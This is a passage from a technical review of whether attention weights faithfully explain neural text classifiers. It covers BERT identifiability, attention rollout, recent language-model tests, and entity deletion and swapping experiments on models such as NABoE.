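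A second remedy similarly encouraged the network to keep track of individual words, by training it to predict randomly hidden words from their context as well as classify the text. Equal weights then lowered the score on the baseball and hockey posts by 76.3 points. Attaching each word's embedding to its encoded vector did much less. On SST, equal weights lowered that version's score by only 1.9 points, probably because the encoded half of the vector could still contain information from the rest of the sentence.

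Extra recurrent layers had the opposite effect. With three layers and no penalty, using equal or shuffled attention weights made no measurable difference on the baseball and hockey posts and lowered the score on AG News by at most 0.1 points. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that a deep enough encoder can make the final attention weights almost irrelevant.

Some of the larger losses need careful interpretation. With equal weights, the tied network's F1 score on IMDB fell to about 31, well below what guessing would achieve on a balanced collection. When most words are close to neutral, the average over a long review is also close to neutral, and a small constant in the classifier can push nearly every review into the same class. In that case, the loss is weak evidence of how good the original weights were.

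Sensitivity also differs from faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder call weights faithful when they fall mostly on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausible. The results for tied networks show that the output depends on the weights and that each position holds more of its own word, but not that the word with the largest weight decided the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder themselves write that the method is "by no means foolproof".

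### Attention inside a transformer

A recurrent classifier of this kind has one list of attention weights per document. A transformer has many more, because each layer contains several parallel units, called heads, and in each head every position computes its own weighted average over all positions. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives about 2.4 million weights for a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

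Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of a token remains at its own position in BERT. They measured how much each encoded vector changes when each input token is changed slightly, and scaled these amounts to add up to 1 for each vector. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own.

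Brunner and colleagues could still match 93% of the last layer's vectors to the right token by applying a learned linear transformation and then searching for the most similar token in the same input. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so if every token contributed equally, each would make up about 1.7% of a vector. A share of 10.7% is well above that and can be enough to tell which token a vector started as. But a reader who treats the attention weight on that vector as a weight on the token ignores the other 89% of the vector, which comes from the rest of the input.

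They also proved that many different weights can produce exactly the same output from a head. The argument is the one that gave NABoE at least $K - C$ ways to trade weight between entities. A head in BERT produces 64 numbers, and its weights must add up to 1, so a text of $n$ tokens leaves at least

$$n - 64 - 1$$

independent ways to change the weights at a position without changing the output. With 128 tokens there are at least 63. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect, and call the rest effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removed a large peak of attention on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage.

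*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, a 2021 follow-up, objects that this proof leaves out how a head computes its weights, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to weights inserted by hand. A head gets its raw scores by comparing a query with each token's key vector, and the size of the key vectors also limits which weights are possible. The paper therefore proposes smaller key vectors.

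### The vector behind the weight

The peak on separators has a simpler explanation. A head first transforms each incoming vector $x_j$ into another vector, $f(x_j)$, and then computes

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) .$$

A large weight on a very short vector adds little to this sum. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the whole product, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. If a separator has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5, its product has length 0.3. If OPEC has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5, its product has length 0.5, so it adds more than the separator does.

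They applied this to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators, full stops and commas had large weights, but their products were generally small. Among separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so short vectors tended to offset large weights. This supports an earlier study's suggestion that a head puts its weight on the separator when no other token is useful, because the weights must add up to 1.

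Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), while attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). A display of BERT's attention weights alone would therefore miss most of how BERT reduces the influence of common words.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested both measures on translation, using German and English word pairs that people had marked as corresponding. In the best layer, choosing the word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the word with the largest product gave 25.0%. GIZA++, a standard alignment program, had an error rate of 21.0%.

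Length still leaves out direction. If a head's output went straight to a linear classifier, the contribution of item $j$ to class $c$ could be no larger than

$$|w_c \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)| \le \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert ,$$

but it could be anything down to zero, and it could count for or against the class. Long vectors that point in opposite directions can also cancel each other. The length of the product is therefore a good way to rule items out, and a weaker way to find out which ones decided a prediction.

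### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get a table of weights $W^{(\ell)}$. Each layer of a transformer also adds its input to its output, so the method mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a token passing straight through. It then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

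$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2} W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)} .$$

The classifier receives the final vector of a special token, and that token's row of $R$ estimates how much of each input token reaches that vector. The same kind of multiplication gave OPEC its share of 0.60 in the three-word example. The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the top layer.

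They tested both on a small six-layer transformer that reads a sentence up to its verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", it has to rely on "key". They compared each method with gradients and with the effect of blanking out one token at a time. The last column of the table comes from DistilBERT on 100 film-review sentences. All figures are rank correlations for the last layer.

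| Method | Blanking out, verbs | Gradients, verbs | Gradients, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On verbs, rollout is a clear improvement over the last layer's weights. But the first layer's weights alone reached a correlation of 0.69 with blanking out, almost as high as rollout through all six layers. In that layer the vectors have hardly mixed, so each position still mostly represents its own token. On film reviews, the task closest to text classification, all three correlations are close to zero. Neely and colleagues found that importance measures agree poorly with one another in DistilBERT, so the gradients may be partly responsible for these low correlations.

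Rollout assumes that the straight path and the attention path are equally important in every layer, ignores the length and direction of the vectors, and leaves out the other computations between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses it only to describe how attention spreads information, not as an exact account of what happens to the vectors. Rollout also gives the same shares for every class, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers.

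Rollout has another difficulty with most large language models, which read only from left to right. Every position can attend to the first tokens but few can attend to the last ones, so Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour the start of a text. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and scored its highlights on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures how the output changes.

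### Recent tests on language models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from 3,270 yes-or-no questions with accompanying passages, and recorded how much each deletion moved a model towards "yes" or "no". Across the five open models they compared, one model's average attention explained a median of 90% of the variation in another's attention, but a median of only 0.5% of the variation in that other model's deletion effects. Rollout did no better (0.3%).

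Attention's low figure probably isn't due only to comparing different models, because deletion effects in one open model explained a median of 40% of those in another. If attention closely tracked deletion effects within a model, it should have explained more than 0.5% of them in a different model.

Another reason the test is harsh on attention is that deletion effects can be negative, while attention weights can't. Even a measure that ranked every sentence correctly by the size of its effect could therefore score near zero. Chlenski and colleagues found that the size of the change in a model's final vector, which also has no sign, explained a median of only 6.5%, even though it is one of the factors that make up the deletion effect. The test's result on attention is strong evidence that attention doesn't show which answer a sentence supports, but weaker evidence about whether it finds the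 sentences that matter.

*ICE* uses a test that suits attention better, and its results are more favourable. It keeps the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deletes the rest, and checks how often this preserves the model's original prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. Across seven language models and four tasks, attention beat more than half of the random selections in 24 of 28 combinations. The success rate ranged from 44% for GPT-2 to 95% for a Qwen model on the same IMDB reviews, and from 48% to 71% on AG News. Given this variation, a reader would have to run the test on the particular model before trusting its weights.

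### Moving the attention and watching the output

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether changing a language model's attention changes its behaviour. Their models predict the next word rather than classify texts. They added a constant of up to 2 to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, tokens they thought might help a model carry information across a sentence. At the highest setting, average attention on these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

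Predictions did not improve as Dangal and Shakya had expected. GPT-2 and a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters showed no significant gain at any distance from the relevant word. A 3-billion-parameter LLaMA got worse by up to 5.0 percentage points, but that result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by 2.8 points when the relevant word was 15 tokens back and worsened by 1.5 points when it was 40 tokens back, for a net effect of about zero. They conclude that attention averages mostly describe a computation that happens elsewhere.

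The intervention may have been weaker than it looks. Adding 2 to a token's raw score multiplies its attention weight relative to tokens with unchanged scores by $e^2$, or about 7.4. In a single head with no other score changes, a rise of only 16% to 24% would mean these tokens already held roughly 80% of the attention. If they didn't, something else in the network must have offset most of the change. Dangal and Shakya also checked the rise only at a distance of 5 tokens, although many of the missing effects were at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

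One of their arguments supports the opposite conclusion. They asked the models to recall a name from among several similar facts, and they count the gap between OPT and the smaller LLaMA as evidence against attention. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA in 58.5%. But OPT's attention also fell less with distance (by 82%, against 90%), so the model that kept more attention on distant words recalled them better. The trend within each model supports their conclusion more, because both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

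Inserting a comma had a clearer effect. At a distance of 80 tokens, a comma at a likely clause boundary lowered GPT-2's probability for the right word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for a random word at a random place. Dangal and Shakya suggest that the comma adds a vector that can collect information from the words before it, while their change to the attention only gave more weight to existing vectors. The comparison changes both the token and its place, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Still, the suggestion fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the effect of a weight depends on the vector it multiplies.

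### When attention provably finds the right token

Theory can show that attention picks out the informative items under simple conditions. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies documents of $L$ tokens whose vectors are random noise. In the positive class, a few randomly placed tokens also contain a fixed signal of strength $\theta$. The attention step compares each token with a learned query, and a linear classifier receives the weighted average of the token vectors.

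They prove that for very long documents, with the best possible parameters, this classifier makes almost no errors if

$$\theta > \sqrt{2 \log L} .$$

The threshold arises because the largest of $L$ random noise values is typically close to $\sqrt{2 \log L}$. A stronger signal stands out, and softmax can put nearly all the weight on it. Uniform attention dilutes the signal across all the tokens, so the signal's strength must grow faster than $\sqrt{L}$. For 1,000 tokens, $\sqrt{2 \log L}$ is about 3.7 and $\sqrt{L}$ is about 32. Softmax's advantage disappeared when Barnfield and colleagues scored each token separately, so that raising one token's weight no longer lowered the others.

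They also analysed training and found that after two steps, the query already points partly along the signal. With more training data, the two nearly align. But the query can align in the wrong direction, giving informative tokens less weight than noise. Whether this happens depends on the share of positive documents, the learning rates and several other quantities. For the usual training objective, a suitable learning rate prevents it when the two classes differ in size.

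Even in this favourable setting, the largest weight is informative only in positive documents. In negative documents it falls on noise. Similarly, the weights hardly mattered for Jain and Wallace's patients without diabetes.

The proof assumes that each token's noise is independent of the rest, which is no longer true once an encoder mixes the tokens. The signal could then be present at every position, as OPEC is in the three-word example, leaving no single token for the query to pick out. NABoE has no encoder, but it doesn't fit the proof's model well either, because related entities have similar vectors and its attention has only two parameters and no freely learned query.

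### Entity tokens in LUKE

Yamada and Shindo later worked on *LUKE* (2020), a transformer that takes entities as input tokens alongside words. If a story's input includes an entity token for OPEC, a first-layer weight on that position is a weight on OPEC, and it is clear which meaning of the name the program used. An ordinary transformer doesn't offer this, because it can split a long name into several word pieces.

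The link weakens after the first layer. LUKE produces contextualized vectors for both words and entities, so OPEC's vector takes in information from the rest of the story, and the other vectors take in information from OPEC's. LUKE's attention mechanism distinguishes between words and entities, which raised scores slightly, for example from 90.7 to 91.4 F1 on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test. These gains suggest that the distinction helps with the tasks, but they don't measure how much information about OPEC remains in its own vector.

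Researchers could measure this mixing with the methods that Brunner and colleagues applied to words, or limit it by training LUKE with a penalty like Tutek and Šnajder's on the entity positions alone. The penalty would keep each entity's vector close to its starting point while still letting the word vectors mix. The entity weights would still not fully explain the decision, because the text also contains the word "OPEC", and its information can reach the classifier without passing through the entity token.

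## Changing the entities in the text

An analyst can delete a name from the text, run the trained model again and compare the two outputs. Deleting the name removes its influence on the output, whether that influence came through an entity vector, a word vector or an encoder. Masking replaces the name with a neutral placeholder, and swapping replaces it with another name of the same type. None of these methods requires access to the model's internal values, so they work on any classifier.

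### Why deleting a name differs from zeroing its weight

In NABoE, setting an entity's attention weight to zero removes its vector from the entity average and leaves the other weights in the same proportions. Deleting the entity's name from the text also removes the name's other candidate entities, and it takes the name's words out of the average word vector. NABoE compares every remaining entity with that word vector, so all their cosines change, and so do the ratios between their weights.

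Suppose a story about a company takeover contains three entities, all with a commonness of 0.9. The attention parameters are again 4 for cosine and 2 for commonness. The cosine is 0.50 for both ExxonMobil and Petroleum, and 0.45 for Tender offer. Without the oil company's name, the average word vector moves away from oil, so Petroleum's cosine falls to 0.42 and Tender offer's rises to 0.50. Positive margins favour *crude* over *acq*.

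| Entity | Own margin | Original weight | ExxonMobil's weight set to zero | Name deleted from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | +1.0 | 0.355 | 0 | none |
| Petroleum | +2.0 | 0.355 | 0.550 | 0.421 |
| Tender offer | −2.0 | 0.290 | 0.450 | 0.579 |
| Margin for the story | | +0.48 | +0.20 | −0.32 |

The classifier still chooses *crude* when ExxonMobil's attention weight is set to zero, but it chooses *acq* when the name is deleted. Both results are correct, since setting the weight to zero measures only the effect of ExxonMobil's own vector, while deleting the name also measures the effect of the name increasing attention to Petroleum.

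The choice of placeholder matters too. Yamada and Shindo made NABoE ignore words and entities that occurred fewer than three times in the collection, so swapping ExxonMobil for a very obscure company amounts to deleting it. A placeholder such as "company" could instead add a new entity to the list, because the dictionary may contain it as a name. A made-up string of letters is safer for this model.

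### Removing the most attended sentences

The statute-prediction model in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* has three sets of attention weights for each statute. Its explanation for a predicted statute is the top sentence from each set, so an explanation contains one to three sentences. The study deleted these sentences and checked whether the model still predicted the statute. It then repeated the check with only these sentences left in the case.

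| Collection | Predictions tested | Lost without the sentences | Kept with only the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian court cases, 100 statutes | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

Losing 43% of predictions after deleting at most three sentences is a considerable effect, since the Indian cases average 57 sentences. The European cases average 72, and the study suggests that their length and repetition explain the low figure of 12.2%. That fits the 90.2% in the last column. If a case describes the same ill-treatment several times, any one description may be enough for the prediction, so the model can do without the one it weighted most.

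The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen sentences, so the percentages are harder to interpret. A model choosing among only ten articles might predict a common one from almost any three sentences, and the 90.2% figure would then be weak evidence about attention.

In this model, deleting a sentence has the same effect as setting its attention weights to zero and rescaling the others. The model encodes each sentence separately and ignores sentence order, so a deletion can't change any other sentence's vector. The only exception is when a case exceeds the model's limit of 150 sentences, because a deletion then lets another sentence in.

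The researchers also found that some case descriptions contained correct labels. One said that the police had registered an offence "under Sections 498A, 506B, 324", and two of those sections were among the correct labels. They masked every number in the texts before training. Without that step, the model might have learned to copy labels from the sentence that named the statute. The attention weights might then have been highest on that sentence, and the deletion test might have confirmed that the prediction depended on it, so the explanation would have been faithful even though the model was copying the answer.

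### Hiding names and training again

Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, trained classifiers to read the facts of a case and predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. In a case about a police beating, a hierarchical attention network gave high weights to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv" and the "City Prosecutor's office". The researchers thought the place names might indicate bias.

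To find out, they used a program to replace every name it recognised with a type tag, so that "Kharkiv" became LOCATION, and then trained the models again. The table gives average F1 scores, which for the neural networks are taken over five runs.

| Model | With names | With type tags |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word counts | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 79.5 | 78.9 |
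| Hierarchical attention network | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 |

The hierarchical attention network, which had highlighted "Kharkiv", lost only 0.3 points. Its scores with type tags had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs, so the experiment could have missed a loss of a point or two. BERT's loss of 1.9 points is more convincing because its scores varied less. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that BERT overfitted to names because training could adjust its word vectors, while the other networks' word vectors stayed fixed.

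A retrained network can switch to other clues, so these results don't show that the original network ignored "Kharkiv". A more direct test would leave the original network unchanged and consistently replace all the Ukrainian names in the case with names from another country. If the predicted probability of a violation changed, the names would be responsible.

A retrained classifier can easily replace even a nearly perfect clue with others. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a fake-news collection in which all the real articles came from one news agency. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After Verma removed the word, a subject field that gave away the label, and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 score of a linear classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Even without the 1,000 words that had the largest weights,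 the score was 0.926.

Verma concludes that the remaining signal is editorial style, and that many words each contribute a little to it. DistilBERT scored 0.999 on the same kind of test. But when the test articles covered different topics, its average precision (how well it ranks fake articles above real ones) fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the linear classifier. On a separate collection of short political claims, none of the models ranked false claims much better than chance.

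### When the meaning of a name changes

The class that a name predicts sometimes changes over time, which allows a similar test without editing the text. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted true and fake news items on Weibo, a Chinese social network. From 2010 to 2017, 3% of the 29 items that mentioned Donald Trump were fake. In 2018, 67% of 144 were. For Lionel Messi, the share rose from none of 8 items to 89% of 95 between the same periods. A detector that had learned to classify items about either man as true would have done badly on those items in 2018.

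Zhu and colleagues tried to keep detectors from learning such links. During training they combined each detector's score, $r_P$, with the score of a second network that saw only the entities, $r_E$:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(0.8\, r_P + 0.2\, r_E\big) .$$

Here $\sigma$ converts the combined score into a probability that the item is fake. The entity network could learn to associate Messi with real news, which made the detector less likely to learn the same association. After training, the researchers discarded the entity network and used $r_P$ alone.

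All five detectors improved on the 2018 items. For example, the F1 score rose from 76.0 to 77.1 for BERT and from 71.7 to 73.2 for a recurrent network with attention. These gains are indirect evidence that the detectors had relied on entities. However, the new training also deleted or masked random words and entities, which may explain part of the gains, and the results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

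The gains were generally smaller on GossipCop, an English collection. Its items average 606 words, compared with 120 on Weibo, and the researchers suggest that longer texts contain more clues besides the entities. This remedy would not work for NABoE-entity, where the entity average is the classifier's only input. In NABoE-full or M-BoE, an analyst could drop the entity term from the class score and see which decisions change, though the rest of the model was trained with that term included.

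### Swapping one person for another

In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) tested two trained classifiers without changing them. One scored comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the other scored sentiment from −1 to 1. The toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69, although the sentences are equally hostile.

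For a larger test, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, all containing a pronoun such as "he" or "she". They replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures, one at a time. Because they started from pronouns, the sample wasn't limited to comments already about particular people.

The gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores across names averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. This gap depends on the most extreme scores, so it tends to grow as researchers try more names. The average effect of any single name on toxicity in Reddit comments was much smaller, ranging from a fall of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03.

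Small changes in score can still change labels. Prabhakaran and colleagues found that, depending on the cut-off for toxicity, 10% to 40% of the comments that the classifier labelled toxic before or after a swap had that label in only one version. The share of all comments that changed label could be much lower, because these percentages leave out comments that were not labelled toxic in either version.

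Names had more effect on comments with low toxicity scores (correlation −0.48). When a comment contains an obvious insult, the name adds little. A test that uses only clear-cut examples could therefore miss most of a classifier's reliance on names.

Swapping one entity for another is a fair test only if the correct label stays the same. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. In topic classification, replacing OPEC with the World Health Organization in a story about production quotas may likewise produce a story that no longer belongs under *crude* or makes no sense. Replacing the buyer in a takeover story with another company is a fair test because the story still belongs under *acq*.

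### Stripping the names from 20 Newsgroups

The personal names and universities in NABoE's table of top entities suggest that a classifier can recognise a newsgroup by its regular members. *Real world datasets*, part of the documentation for the software library scikit-learn, contains a simple test of this. A naive Bayes classifier sorts posts from four groups, *alt.atheism*, *talk.religion.misc*, *comp.graphics* and *sci.space*. The library can strip headers, signatures and quoted passages from the posts.

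| Training posts | Test posts | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Stripped | 0.773 |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.770 |

The second row shows the result for the original classifier, which scored 10.9 points lower when the extra text was removed. Some of that drop could have occurred because the stripped posts were unfamiliar to it, but the classifier trained on stripped posts did no better. Unlike the fake-news classifier without "Reuters", that classifier could not make up for the missing text by using what remained.

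Names account for only part of the 10.9 points. Headers also contain technical fields that some groups use more often than others, and quoted passages contain arguments about the group's subject. The result also concerns a word-based classifier, not NABoE.

scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* provides a second example, which involves names more directly. It trains a linear classifier and lists the words with the largest average effect on each class. Each effect is the word's coefficient multiplied by its average value in the training posts, so the list resembles the table of contributions that would improve on NABoE's attention table. The top word for *alt.atheism* was "keith", ahead of "god", and "caltech" came fifth. Both "keith" and "caltech" appear in the email address of a member named Keith Allan Schneider, which other members quoted in their replies.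 After the posts were stripped and the classifier was retrained, neither word was in the top five.

Gregg Jaeger, Fred Rice and Rutgers University in NABoE's table look like the same kind of clue, so NABoE's accuracy of 86.3% probably depends partly on such names. How much it depends on them is unknown, because Yamada and Shindo report no test on stripped posts.

The documentation also shows why a list of top features can't replace the test. An older page, scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, lists the naive Bayes classifier's top ten features for each group, including "livesey", "keith", "sandvik" and "henry". The current page gives a list for a classifier with the same settings and the same F1 score, but that list is mostly words like "the", "of" and "to". Someone who saw only the current list would find no sign of the members' names, although the loss from stripping is the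 same on both pages.

Stripping is also incomplete. scikit-learn calls its own filter "far from perfect". *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) explains that the signature filter looks for a single line set apart at the end of a post, so it misses many signatures. The study's method for finding related words still identified individual authors perfectly, including Gordon Banks, who always added the same quotation about scepticism. *Why Should I Trust You?* likewise reports that a classifier for atheism and Christianity picked up the names of prolific members even after headers were removed. The score of 0.770 may therefore still overstate how well the classifier recognises subjects.

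### Clues that cover for each other

Deleting several entities together can reveal that a classifier relies on them even when deleting each one alone has little effect. Suppose the classifier gives a story a probability of 0.95 for *crude*. Deleting OPEC lowers it to 0.93 and deleting Petroleum lowers it to 0.92, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40.

Deleting one word at a time is especially misleading for some classifiers. *Why Should I Trust You?* tested explanation methods on classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so the researchers knew which words mattered. A method that removed words one at a time was much worse at finding those words for decision trees than for a linear classifier, because changing a single word often had no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME, which removes many random combinations of words, found more than 90% of the important words for both.

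Larger deletions make the text more unnatural. Replacing names with other names keeps the sentences grammatical, so it is better for removing several names at once, provided the true class stays the same. Deletions are safer for a bag-of-entities model such as NABoE than for a transformer, because NABoE ignores word order and broken grammar can't affect it. But a deletion can still join the words on either side into a different name that is in NABoE's dictionary.

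### From a table to a test

*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* offers a model for moving from a list to a test. 

This 2022 paper combined importance scores across a whole collection of comments to find the terms that mattered most to a toxicity classifier. It then added these terms to other comments and masked them in toxic ones. These terms raised the predicted toxicity most when added and lowered it most when masked. Identity terms that earlier researchers had suspected of causing bias had little effect.

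An analyst could test a row of NABoE's table in the same way. The steps below use OPEC under *crude* as an example, and each tests a stronger interpretation of the table than the last.

1. **Training taught the model to favour OPEC.** Make the same table with an untrained version of the model, and list the most frequent entities in oil stories. If OPEC ranks as high in both, its place in the table is no evidence for this reading.
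2. **OPEC supports *crude*.** In the stories that the model classifies as *crude*, calculate OPEC's contribution to the lead over the runner-up, adding up repeated mentions. A contribution that is usually zero or negative refutes the reading.
3. **Decisions depend on OPEC.** Delete every mention of OPEC, and in a second copy delete another name with as many mentions. If the lead falls no further without OPEC than without the other name, the reading fails for OPEC alone. Deleting OPEC together with Petroleum then shows whether the two cover for each other.
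4. **OPEC itself matters, and not just the presence of an organisation.** Swap it for several organisations that are common in the training stories and have similar commonness. Someone who hasn't seen the predictions should first confirm that each story still belongs under *crude*. If the lead stays about the same with every substitute, the reading is wrong.
5. **OPEC pushes any story towards *crude*.** Add it to stories from other classes, and add the substitutes to copies of the same stories. The reading fails if OPEC raises the *crude* score no more than the substitutes do.

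The analyst should choose the stories at random and decide in advance how large a change counts. Small samples give only rough answers. If 10 of 50 decisions change, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

The *acq* story about ExxonMobil and ZENEX, which NABoE classified as *crude*, is well suited to a swap because it would still be about an acquisition if airlines replaced both oil companies. If NABoE still predicted *crude*, the company names could not fully explain the error. If it switched to *acq*, the analyst could make the same swap in takeover stories that NABoE classified correctly, to see how often oil companies' names shift its prediction towards *crude*.

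An analyst can test why the Department of Defense appears in the *rec.motorcycles* row by adding "DoD" to posts from other groups. If NABoE has learned "DoD" as the mark of a motorcyclists' club, those posts' scores for *rec.motorcycles* should rise. If they don't, that reading is wrong. If they rise just as much when the analyst adds "Pentagon" or "US Army", the classifier has linked motorcycles with the military.
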